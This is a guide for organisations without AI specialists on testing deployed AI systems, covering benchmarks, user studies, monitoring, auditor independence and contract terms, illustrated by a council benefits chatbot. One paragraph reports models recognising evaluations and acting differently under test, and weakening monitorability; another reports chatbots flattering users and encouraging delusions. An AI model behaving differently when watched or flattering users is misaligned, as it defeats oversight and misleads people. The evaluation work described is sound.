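# How organisations without AI specialists can test AI systems in real use and keep testing them after launch

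## Why laboratory results do not show how a deployed AI system behaves

Testing an AI system in use means finding out how a product built on artificial intelligence (AI) behaves with the people, questions and records involved in daily work. In laboratory testing, researchers give many models the same prepared tasks and compare their scores. These scores are plentiful, and suppliers quote them freely. A hospital, council, broadcaster, charity or firm deciding whether to rely on a product often has no AI specialist on its staff, and a score from an outside laboratory may be the only number it has.

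A model is the trained component that produces outputs. A large language model, the kind used in chatbots, takes in text and generates more text. Members of the public usually use a model as part of an AI system, which is the whole product in use, made up of the model and its instructions, data sources, settings, interface and users. The supplier is the company that provides the model or the finished system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work or services. For example, a council might buy a chatbot that answers questions about benefits on its website from a software firm, which rents the model from a large AI company. The council is the deployer, and it depends on two suppliers but has a contract with only one.

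A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that researchers use to compare models under controlled conditions. MedQA, a common benchmark in medicine, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. The score measures how often the model picks the right option once an examiner has gathered the relevant facts, left out most of the irrelevant ones and written the question clearly.

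### What differs between the test and the job

Residents who use a council's chatbot write differently from people who set exams. One might ask "they cut my hours do i still get it", and the chatbot has to work out which benefit "it" is. A model that scores well on exam questions about welfare law may still handle this message badly, and published benchmarks are unlikely to contain it. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) argues that organisations without evaluation staff fall back on ready-made tools, which seldom address the questions they care about. Its worked example is a publicly owned rail operator that wants software to rank job applicants. The operator's managers want to know whether the tool saves time or creates rework, and whether staff will come to rely on it too heavily. An accuracy score does not measure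 these things, or the effect of the ranking on which applications a tired recruiter reads first.

The format in which a model has to answer can change whether it answers correctly. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave each of five models the same asthma emergency 25 times in each of two formats. When the models had to reply with a single letter from A to D, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended it every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

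Natural wording does not always produce better answers. The same team then ran 60 published cases through six models, and versions rewritten as ordinary patient messages, with free-text answers, scored slightly lower than the exam-style originals (78.7% against 81.8%). On the four clear emergencies among them, the models rated the case as too mild in 17% of exam-style answers and 50% of free-text ones. However, every free-text answer that rated an emergency as too mild still advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the four-point scale counted as too slow. Part of the measured failure therefore came from converting written advice into a letter rating. Newer versions have since superseded all of these models, but the problem comes from the testing method, so it will affect tests of newer models too.

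A benchmark of the model in the council's chatbot does not test the rest of the chatbot, which includes the software firm's written instructions and a search of the council's web pages before each answer. If one of those pages still shows last year's savings limit, the chatbot will quote it, however well the model scores. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) explains that a modern system often has several models inside a longer chain of data collection, software and human decisions, and that a fault can start at any link. The paper adds that companies can engineer a good benchmark result, and cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a precedent.

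A test can also miss a fault by chance. A language model usually picks each piece of its reply partly at random, so two identical requests can get different answers. Suppose the council's chatbot wrongly tells people, one time in ten, that students can never get help with council tax. A tester who asks once has a 90% chance of seeing a correct answer. Ten separate attempts cut the chance of missing the fault to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If 200 residents ask the question over a year, about 20 of them will get the wrong answer. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a comparison of three models on patients' questions about breathing problems, found GPT-5.5 the most consistent when the researchers repeated a question. All three models still rated some cases as less urgent than they were.

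Conditions also change after launch. Benefit rates go up in April, a factory closes and a new group of people starts asking about redundancy, or the software firm switches to a different model. Vadlamani and colleagues also mention users who change their habits in response to a system's outputs, and uses that nobody planned. Any resulting change in performance over time is called drift. Performance can also vary between places. For example, software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can do worse in a hospital whose records were not used to train it.

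A newer complication is that models often state that they recognise an evaluation, speculate about its purpose and occasionally change their behaviour in response, as Hsu and Arnesen (2026) note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models in safety tests at OpenAI with the same models in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. A deployer therefore cannot assume that tests always make a system look better than it is in use. It can write test cases that look like ordinary traffic, spelling mistakes included, to give the model fewer clues about the test and its purpose. Watching a system in use may be getting harder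 as well. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that the institute's tests before release indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### An experiment with 1,298 people

The largest gap in most benchmarks is that they don't include the user. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) measured this gap directly in a randomised study. The tests ran from 21 August to 14 October 2024 on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the percentages are out of date, but the design remains one of the clearest demonstrations of what a laboratory score leaves out.

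Three doctors wrote ten short scenarios about common complaints, such as a sudden terrible headache or gallstone pain, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action. The five options were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario could plausibly indicate. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and assigned them at random to one of four groups. Three groups each talked to one of the models, without knowing which. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each person chose a course of action for up to two scenarios and named the conditions behind each choice.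 The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models, with no human in between, 60 times per scenario.

| Bean and colleagues, tests of August–October 2024 | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant: mentioned a relevant condition | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
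| Model alone: chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

The table shows roughly where the knowledge was lost. Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition appeared in 95% of answers when the model had the whole scenario, in about 69% of conversations with a participant, and in under 35% of participants' own answers. The rate was therefore about 26 percentage points lower in conversations than when the model had the whole scenario, and at least another 34 points lower in participants' own answers.

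The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the opening message left out facts that the model needed. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In seven of the 16, the person gave more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The models also made errors. Two people described a bleed on the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words, though only one said that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care, which was the right advice, and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Across all the conversations, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants went on to list, 38.7% were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at telling correct suggestions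 from incorrect ones.

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests could have predicted how people fared with the models. The first used 236 MedQA questions on the same conditions. The models' scores on these questions had little relation to their users' results, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. The second test replaced the participants with a language model instructed to play a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients did better than the real ones, choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time. They were also oddly uniform: in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they were right either every time or never. Their results predicted those of real people only weakly for the course of action, and not at all for naming conditions. This is a reason for deployers to be cautious about having one chatbot test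 another, though a better simulation might do better.

The study has limits. Participants were paid £2.25 to act as patients, without the pain or fear of real illness, and people who are really ill might describe their symptoms more fully, or less. The scenarios covered only common complaints. Newer models may also be better at asking for missing facts. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether people using them will benefit. That is a reason to repeat the experiment with current systems, and the cost is not prohibitive. Paying 1,298 people £2.25 each comes to about £2,900, before platform fees and staff time, and a council that wants to watch 40 residents use its chatbot needs far less.

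### What benchmarks are still good for

Benchmarks are cheap, quick and the same for every candidate, so they are a reasonable way to shorten a list. If the council is choosing between five products and the model inside one of them does badly at reading a plain paragraph of rules or adding up a weekly income, the council can drop that product without involving residents. A model that fails on clearly stated questions is unlikely to do better on muddled ones. However, a model that passes may still fail when the questions are muddled.

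The gap between models' scores also has to be large to guide a choice between them. In the 60-case experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 came first of six models in the exam format, with 85.8%, but fifth when the same cases arrived as patient messages and the models answered in free text. The other five, which had scored within a point of one another in the exam format, also changed places. A deployer who chose the top model for its four-point lead would have relied on a result that depended on the format as much as on the model. Where all the leading models score close to the maximum, as they now do on medical licensing exams, the benchmark cannot be used to tell them apart.

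### What there is to watch after launch

The fullest official survey of what to monitor once an AI system is in use is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as AI 800-4. The survey defines monitoring broadly, as any measurement of a system after it has gone into at least partial operation, and sorts it into six overlapping categories. The examples in the table apply these categories to the council's chatbot.

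| Category | What the deployer wants to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Staff put the same 100 benefits questions to the chatbot every month and count the correct answers. |
| Operational | Is the service steady across its infrastructure? | Staff log how often the chatbot times out on busy mornings. |
| Human factors | Are the outputs good and clear for the people who use them? | Staff ask residents to explain in their own words what the chatbot told them to do. |
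| Security | Can someone attack or misuse the system? | A tester tries to coax out details of another person's claim. |
| Compliance | Does the system meet laws, standards and policies? | The data protection officer checks how long the supplier keeps the conversations. |
| Large-scale impacts | What wider effects does the system have on people? | The council checks whether fewer eligible people claim once the chatbot replaces the phone line. |

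NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began with 23 papers, then followed their citations and experts' suggestions until it had 87. It also held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by category and type of problem, and the team did the same with extracts from the papers. The result is a categorised list of what practitioners find difficult. It focuses mainly on generative systems such as chatbots and does not test any monitoring method.

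Its central finding is that agreed practices and validated methods are still scarce. One workshop participant remarked, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others asked whether anybody had assessed the monitoring tools already on sale. Methods are scarce partly because what counts as good performance depends on the use, which makes standard tools hard to build. A measure that suits a bank's fraud filter, for example, is of little help with a benefits chatbot. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that the area is relatively underexplored. Vadlamani and colleagues, who adopt the six categories as types of audit, see no good benchmarks for the human factors category. The failures of Bean's participants also fall into this category. A council's own staff have knowledge of it that an AI laboratory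 lacks, because they know what residents ask and how they misunderstand the replies.

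## Choosing who carries out the evaluation

Anyone testing a benefits chatbot needs knowledge of residents and their questions, access to the system, the technical skill to test it and the freedom to report a bad result. No candidate is strong on all four. The people who know most about how a product works usually earn money from selling it, and many people with nothing to gain from sales can only type in questions and read the replies.

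Vadlamani and colleagues group evaluators by how much of a system they can see. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access covers everything inside the system, including the model and its training data. Grey-box access falls in between and might include internal documents, logs or a supervised test copy. In this scheme, a company's own teams have white-box access, hired auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have one or the other. Outside researchers, campaign groups and users have black-box access, but they often come across behaviour that controlled tests do not produce.

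An organisation that buys its AI does not fit the scheme neatly. Vadlamani and colleagues describe internal teams that audit training data and development, which only a supplier can do. The council's staff cannot inspect the model, but they can correct the web pages the chatbot searches, read its conversations if the contract allows, and compare its answers with what happened to residents' claims. The table therefore gives deployers their own row. Apart from the access levels, its entries are rough judgements for a council that buys a chatbot.

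| Evaluator | Access | Subject knowledge | Technical skill | Cost to the council | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | White-box, for the part it built | Weak on local rules and residents | High | Usually within the price | Strong: a bad result can lose the sale |
| Council staff | Own records and web pages; conversations if the contract allows | High | Usually low | Staff time | Moderate: managers may defend a product they chose |
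| Hired testing firm | Grey-box, if the supplier agrees | Low at the start | High | Fees and staff time | Moderate: the client may hire the firm again |
| Regulator or public auditor | Grey-box or white-box, where the law allows | Strong on the law, weaker on local practice | Varies | Staff time to supply records | Low |
| Researchers and campaign groups | Black-box | Varies; high in a welfare rights charity | Varies | Little or none | Little money at stake, but a striking failure helps a paper or a campaign |
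| Users | Black-box | High on their own circumstances, low on the rules | Usually low | Staff time to read reports | Low |

Even the supplier sees only part of the system. The AI company can see inside the model but may never see the software firm's instructions, and the software firm cannot see inside the model.

Users cost the least to involve and run into problems that no tester thought of. American hospitals gained a formal way to report AI errors in August 2026, when the patient-safety organisation ECRI opened its reporting network to them (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). But people only report the errors they notice. If the chatbot wrongly tells a resident that she cannot claim, she may believe it and leave. User reports are a good source of new test questions, but they measure performance poorly because nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing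 how many wrong answers went unreported.

### Independence of payment, method and publication

Independent evaluation means testing by people who did not build the system and do not gain from a good result. An evaluator can be independent in some respects but not others, so it helps to ask separately who pays, who decides what to test and how, and who controls the results.

Payment is the most familiar problem, because a testing firm has a reason to please whoever hires it, and a stronger one if it hopes to sell that client something else. In July 2025 PwC UK (2025) launched a service that provides independent assurance over companies' AI controls. The firm describes this as distinct from its existing work, which includes advising on AI risks and testing AI tools. This separation matters because a firm that assures a system it advised on is partly assessing its own work. The council can ask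 each bidder what it has sold to the software firm or the AI company in recent years.

Who controls the method can matter as much as who pays for the evaluation. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased because it wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending in either group. The two sides could draw opposite conclusions from the same data because they used different definitions of fairness. A supplier that chooses the measure can therefore largely determine the result, even when it hires an honest outsider to do the calculations. The council should settle its own measures and pass marks before anyone runs a test.

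Even if the evaluator is honest, a supplier that commissions five tests and owns the results can publish only the best one. A council can guard against this by writing a right to publish the results into its own contracts. It can also send every result to a committee that did not buy the product.

### Who tests AI in American hospitals

The American Hospital Association (AHA) surveys hospitals every year about their information technology. Since 2023 it has asked how they evaluate predictive AI, which estimates things like a patient's risk of sepsis. The survey provides one of the few national counts of organisations doing their own tests of the AI they use.

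Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reported that 61% of hospitals using predictive AI models in 2023 had checked accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias. The University of Minnesota, where the study's lead author Paige Nong works, gave the same figures. The figures usually quoted for 2024 are 82% and 74%, which looks like a large increase in one year.

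Most of the leap comes from a change in counting. The questions about accuracy and bias were the same in both years, and hospitals could answer that they had evaluated all, most, some, few or none of their models. The 2024 figures count every hospital that had evaluated at least a few. The 2023 figures appear to count only those that had evaluated most or all. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used that cut-off. So did Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, and their results for 2023 were almost the same as Nong's. With each standard applied to both years, the change looks like this:

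| Hospitals using predictive AI that evaluated it on their own data | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy, most or all models | 63% | 71% |
| Bias, at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Bias, most or all models | 45% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch, at least a few models | not asked | 79% |
| Monitoring after launch, most or all models | not asked | 58% |

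Hardly any more hospitals began testing, but those that already tested some of their models began testing more of them. Few hospitals said they did no testing, but in 2024, 15% did not know whether anyone had checked their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had checked for bias. Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8% in a year, which leaves more hospitals not knowing whom to ask for test results.

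The hospitals that test less are mostly those with fewer resources. In 2024, 41% of independent hospitals had checked the accuracy of most or all of their models, compared with 76% of hospitals belonging to a larger group. The figures for monitoring after launch were 38% and 62%. Government-owned hospitals, small hospitals and remote rural ones also lagged. Fierce Healthcare reported that, in the 2023 data, hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them, probably because building and testing need similar skills. Hospitals that used models for billing were less likely to test than those that used them to predict risks to inpatients. Nong's team suspected that hospitals wrongly regard administrative tools as safer. A council could easily make the same mistake by assuming that a chatbot is safe because it only gives information.

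These figures probably overstate how much hospitals test their AI systems. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, and although analysts adjusted for differences such as size, they could not adjust for how much each hospital cared about testing. Respondents, typically heads of information technology, were reporting on their own hospitals. The questionnaire does not measure how thorough an evaluation was, so a quick look at 50 records counts as much as a year's careful comparison.

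In 2024, 74% of the hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluating predictive AI. An AI committee was the most common answer (66%), followed by heads of department (60%), and IT staff came last (41%). Involving the people who use a tool makes sense, but when four bodies are accountable, each may assume that another has done the test. The number of "don't know" answers suggests that this happens.

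Less is known about testing of generative AI, which produces text or images. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, most often to write up notes from recorded consultations. They did not report how many hospitals tested the tools. Only 29% of the hospitals using generative AI had developed any of these tools themselves, compared with 55% for predictive AI. If hospitals that build tools are also more likely to test them, hospitals may test generative tools less than predictive ones. The data to check this should exist, since AHA (2025) added a separate question about evaluating generative AI and AHA (2026) kept it. The 2025 form also changed the monitoring question to cover "accuracy, bias or impact", so a rise in monitoring between 2024 and 2025 might partly reflect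 the new wording.

### Seventeen deployers and their hired testers

Singapore has tried pairing organisations that use AI with professional testers. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. By May it had matched 17 organisations with 16 testing firms from Singapore and eight other places. The systems included Changi Airport's visitor chatbot, a hospital tool that summarises medical reports, and software that drafts emails for a bank's wealth managers. Almost all were already live, some only for a limited group of users.

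The pilot's rules required the tester to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the system, and to test the whole application, not just the model inside it. The deployers chose which risks mattered, so they had a large say in what these outside testers examined. The organisers did not ask to see the results, and the public did not learn how well most of the systems performed. The pilot does document how long testing takes, what goes wrong and who needs to be involved.

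According to the AI Verify Foundation, many of the pilot's tests took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, counting both the deployer's staff and the tester's, though a few took hundreds of hours. The tests were fairly small, mostly a few hundred cases each, because working out what to test took up much of the time. Suppose the council's test takes 80 hours, split evenly between its own staff and an outside firm. At illustrative rates of £30 an hour for staff and £120 for the firm, the test would cost £1,200 in staff time and £4,800 in fees, or £6,000 in total.

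Deployers still had work to do after hiring a specialist. In 13 of the 17 tests, participants had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. The testers also needed people who knew the subject to choose the risks, adapt the measures, label correct answers, check the automated scoring and interpret the results. For example, a standard score for summaries might give equal weight to every important fact in a medical report. A doctor would know that a colonoscopy summary with the wrong number of polyps may be useless, even if the rest is good. The foundation found that organisations accept in theory that they should involve experts early, but underestimate how much of the experts' time testing will take.

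The pilot's organisers wanted to build a market for AI testing, and several of the testing firms contributed articles to the report, so its support for outside testers is unsurprising. The finding about experts is more persuasive because it runs against the commercial interest of firms selling automated tests, which would benefit from telling clients that they can leave everything to the software.

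The pilot became a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes projects of up to three months that end in a published case study or report, which is more than the pilot required participants to publish. The scheme does not provide regulatory approval. Applicants must add something new to the organisers' knowledge, so a council with a fairly ordinary chatbot may not get in. The Edge Singapore reported that 30 applications had been tested by May 2026, which is useful experience but covers a tiny share of the systems in use.

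### What accreditation and assurance cover

A buyer with no AI specialist cannot easily tell a good testing firm from a bad one, so participants in the pilot asked for an accreditation scheme. Singapore launched one on 14 October 2026. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) lists the first five accredited firms as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five were also testers in the pilot. Accreditation lasts a year and covers specific types of testing, so a firm accredited to test a chatbot's accuracy may not be accredited to test its security.

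Under the terms in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, published before the programme launched, an accredited firm's assessment describes a system at the time of the test. It does not cover later changes, differences between deployments, or risks from connecting the system to other companies' products, so the council would still have to check for these itself. The listed criteria for accreditation cover technical skill, track record, finances, readiness and scope of business, but not conflicts of interest, which a buyer should ask about separately.

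Two accredited firms could still reach different verdicts on the same system. Testers in the pilot wanted common standards so that their results would be comparable. Enterprise Singapore has since proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) generative AI.

Some certificates cover the organisation rather than its products. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. In November 2025 BSI, the British standards body, announced that it was the first body the United Kingdom Accreditation Service had accredited to certify companies against this standard (BSI, 2025). A software firm with this certificate has satisfied an outside assessor about how it manages AI, but the certificate does not show that the firm's chatbot gives correct answers about council tax.

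Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a method that examines both the product and the process behind it. They use the word "audit" for a check on a system's results, usually after launch, and "assurance" for a broader review that can begin during development and is meant to lead to improvements. Their prototype has four parts:

- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage
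- interview questions for everyone involved, from managers to the people whom the system affects
- a scoring guide that sets out good practice
- a template for the final report

The team tried the prototype on a large company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report that the method was usable in both settings and exposed problems specific to each system. Much of this evidence comes from researchers applying their own method, and they acknowledge the need for larger and longer studies. For a council, the interviews may be the most useful part of the method to borrow. Asking a call handler and a welfare adviser how they use the chatbot's answers needs no technical skill and can reveal problems that a test of the answers alone would miss.

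### New York's experiment with compulsory audits

A government can require organisations to hire outside evaluators, as New York City did with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. Employers may not use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked each tool for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool picks 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. A common American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination.

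The law covers how audits are done and published, and it bars auditors with a financial stake, other than the audit fee, in the employer or the tool's supplier. But *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, found few published audits. Its 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it applies to their tools. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not cover them.

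Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*, also published in 2024. Auditors said they had difficulty getting data, and people working under the law disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible had received only two complaints in the law's first two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

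None of this proves that the audits themselves were bad. The larger failure was that employers could decide they didn't need one, and hardly anyone checked. A council can repeat this failure on a small scale if it lets the department that bought a system decide whether it is important enough to test. Someone else should keep the list of AI systems and decide which ones need an outside evaluation.

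### Access against independence

The standard objection to all the arrangements described so far is that an outside auditor may lack important data and an internal one may have a conflict of interest, a trade-off Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Access was a problem in the Singapore pilot. Confidentiality, privacy or security rules got in the way of five tests, and in four the testers could not see enough of the steps inside the system. Testers did better work when they could see inside. The British firm Advai, for example, tested Checkmate, a service that checks suspected scams, and designed sharper attacks because it knew how the system passed work from step to step.

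However, an outsider does not need white-box access for every question. If the council wants to know whether residents get correct answers about housing benefit, anyone who knows the rules can check the answers without it. White-box access matters more for finding out why an answer was wrong, or for testing security. The deployer can also give a tester more access. In at least two of the Singapore tests, the deployer let the tester use a staging environment, a working copy of the system kept apart from live users.

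The council can also make insiders more independent, though never completely. It can give the test to staff who did not choose the chatbot and will not be blamed if it fails, and have reviewers mark answers without knowing which product they came from. Banks go further by having a separate risk team check the financial models that staff use, and separate auditors check the risk team. A council with three people to spare cannot do all of this, but it can ask its internal auditor to choose 20 of the marked answers at random and mark them again. If the second set of marks is consistently harsher, the first markers were probably too lenient.

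Outsiders with little access and insiders with little independence also tend to miss different things, which is a reason to use both. The council's staff might excuse a confusing answer because they know what it was supposed to say. A welfare rights charity would not, and it could put the same questions to the public chatbot without needing internal access.

### Dividing the work

In practice, most organisations have to choose how to split the job. The council's benefits staff are better placed than any contractor to decide what a good answer is, and they should keep that task even if the council hires someone for the rest. The split below is for the benefits chatbot.

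| Task | Benefits staff | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the risks to test | Lead, using complaints and common mistakes | Suggests technical risks that staff may not know |
| Write questions and agree correct answers | Lead | Produces many variations of each question |
| Mark the answers | Set the standard and mark a sample | Automates the rest and checks it against the staff's marks |
| Try to extract private data or make the chatbot misbehave | Describe what would do most harm | Leads |
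| Find out why answers are wrong | Correct errors in the council's own web pages | Tests the search, the instructions and the model separately |
| Compare results between groups of residents | Say which groups are at risk | Leads on the statistics |
| Decide whether to launch, restrict or withdraw | Advise the senior manager who decides | Explains how certain the results are |

The council could do the first three tasks without a specialist if it kept the test to about a hundred questions and marked them by hand. It may need a specialist to test security. A benefits officer can ask the chatbot for a neighbour's claim details and see whether it refuses, but a refusal is weak evidence that the chatbot would withstand a skilled attacker. If the chatbot can look up personal records, the council should pay for a specialist before launch. If it only searches public web pages, the money may be better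 spent on giving two experienced benefits officers a week away from their normal work to write and mark the questions.

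## Securing access, data and the right to test

What the council's testers can find out depends on their level of access to the chatbot. Suppose, as before, that the chatbot sometimes tells people that students can never get help with council tax.

### What each level of access shows

Anyone can use the public product, here the chatbot on the council's website. An officer who types in the student question sees what a resident would see, including the links, the layout on a phone and any message that blocks the answer. She can show that the fault exists, but testing by hand is slow. At two minutes a question, 100 questions take over three hours, and asking each one five times takes more than two working days.

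An application programming interface (API) lets one program send questions to another and collect the answers. A tester with an API can ask the student question 500 times overnight and work out how often the answer is wrong. The council's chatbot may have two APIs. The AI company's API connects to the model without the software firm's instructions or the search of the council's web pages. The software firm's API, if it has one, connects to something much closer to the chatbot. A test report should state which API the tester used.

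Conversation logs contain what residents asked and what the chatbot replied, so staff can count how many people asked about students last month and how many got the wrong answer. If the logs also record which web pages the chatbot retrieved, staff can often tell whether the search found the wrong page or the model misread the right one.

Chat logs stop when the resident closes the window. To learn what happened next, the council needs outcome records, such as applications, awards and appeals. If students who used the chatbot apply for reductions less often than students who phoned, the chatbot's wrong answer may be putting them off, though the two groups may differ in other ways. Staff also have to identify residents to link conversations to claims.

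The software firm's instructions and settings are the best place to look for the cause of an error. A tester might find an old line stating that students do not qualify, delete it in a test copy, and ask the question again 100 times. If the error disappears, the line probably caused it.

### Faults that the programming interface misses

Most researchers test through an API because it is quick and cheap. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, checked whether the results also hold for the chat products people use. Between 6 March and 24 May 2026 they sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through the API and through the chat page, within seconds of each other. They ran every prompt five times. Answers through the API were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average, and a little more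 consistent. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4.

The team then tried to make the API behave like the chat page by adding publicly circulated copies of the suppliers' hidden instructions and changing the settings that outsiders can control. Neither reliably closed the gap. Some of the gap may come from differences between the models themselves, because suppliers do not reveal exactly which version the chat page uses. The team also switched off web search where it could, so the comparison leaves out one of the main differences between a product and a bare model.

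*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI shopping advice, found that ChatGPT's search drew mainly on editorial and review sites on the consumer page but shifted towards the websites of manufacturers and brands through the API. A consumer group that tested only the API could therefore wrongly accuse the public product of repeating companies' marketing.

API results can be either better or worse than those from the chat page, so a tester cannot correct them by subtracting a fixed amount. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports on 56 long conversations in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouragement of delusions, through the API as on the chat page. With ChatGPT-5, the chat page was worse, but the difference was smaller. Each combination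 of model and access had only 14 conversations, the two human graders agreed only moderately, and OpenAI has since replaced both models. However, OpenAI's documentation described these API versions as a way to evaluate the chat product, so researchers had good reason to expect the results to match.

Outsiders without API access sometimes build a copy of a product and test the copy. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) considers this for Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot from the education charity Khan Academy. Khanmigo uses a calculator for sums and a copy would not, so a tester would have to ignore the copy's arithmetic mistakes.

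Some faults exist only in the finished product. The council's web page might cut off long answers on a phone, or a filter might block a resident who mentions violence when asking for emergency housing. The council can use an API for questions that need repeating hundreds of times, but someone should also type the whole test set into the live page at least once.

### What to put in the contract

Much of this access needs the supplier's consent, which is easiest to get before the council signs the contract. The periods in the table are suggestions.

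| Term | What to ask for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice before the supplier changes the model, instructions, search or filters; same-day notice of emergency fixes | Staff can repeat their tests before residents use the changed chatbot |
| Fixed model version | The exact name of the version in use, and no switch without notice | Test results may not hold for another version |
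| Retirement date | The date when the AI company will withdraw that version, and a month in which the old and new versions both run | Staff can put the same questions to both |
| Export of logs | Whole conversations in a common file format, with the time, model version and web pages retrieved | Staff can count real errors and trace their causes |
| Permission to test | A right for the council and its chosen testers to run automated and hostile tests, using a test copy for anything that could do damage | The supplier's standard terms may forbid such tests |
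| Permission to publish | A right to publish results after the supplier has had 14 days to correct errors of fact, or longer to repair a security hole | The supplier cannot bury a bad result |
| Incident reports in both directions | The supplier reports faults found by other customers, and the council reports its own, within 72 hours | The same fault may affect many councils |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that when the largest AI companies are audited, the public should get a summary or redacted report, while boards, executives and sometimes regulators get the full one. The same compromise would suit a council.

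The exact name of the model version matters because a name ending in a date normally refers to one release, while one ending in "latest" refers to whatever the supplier currently offers. Wang and colleagues accessed GPT 5.4 under a name ending in 2026-03-05 and GPT 5.3 under one ending in "latest". Kirgis and colleagues got opposite results from the same API name in tests two months apart.

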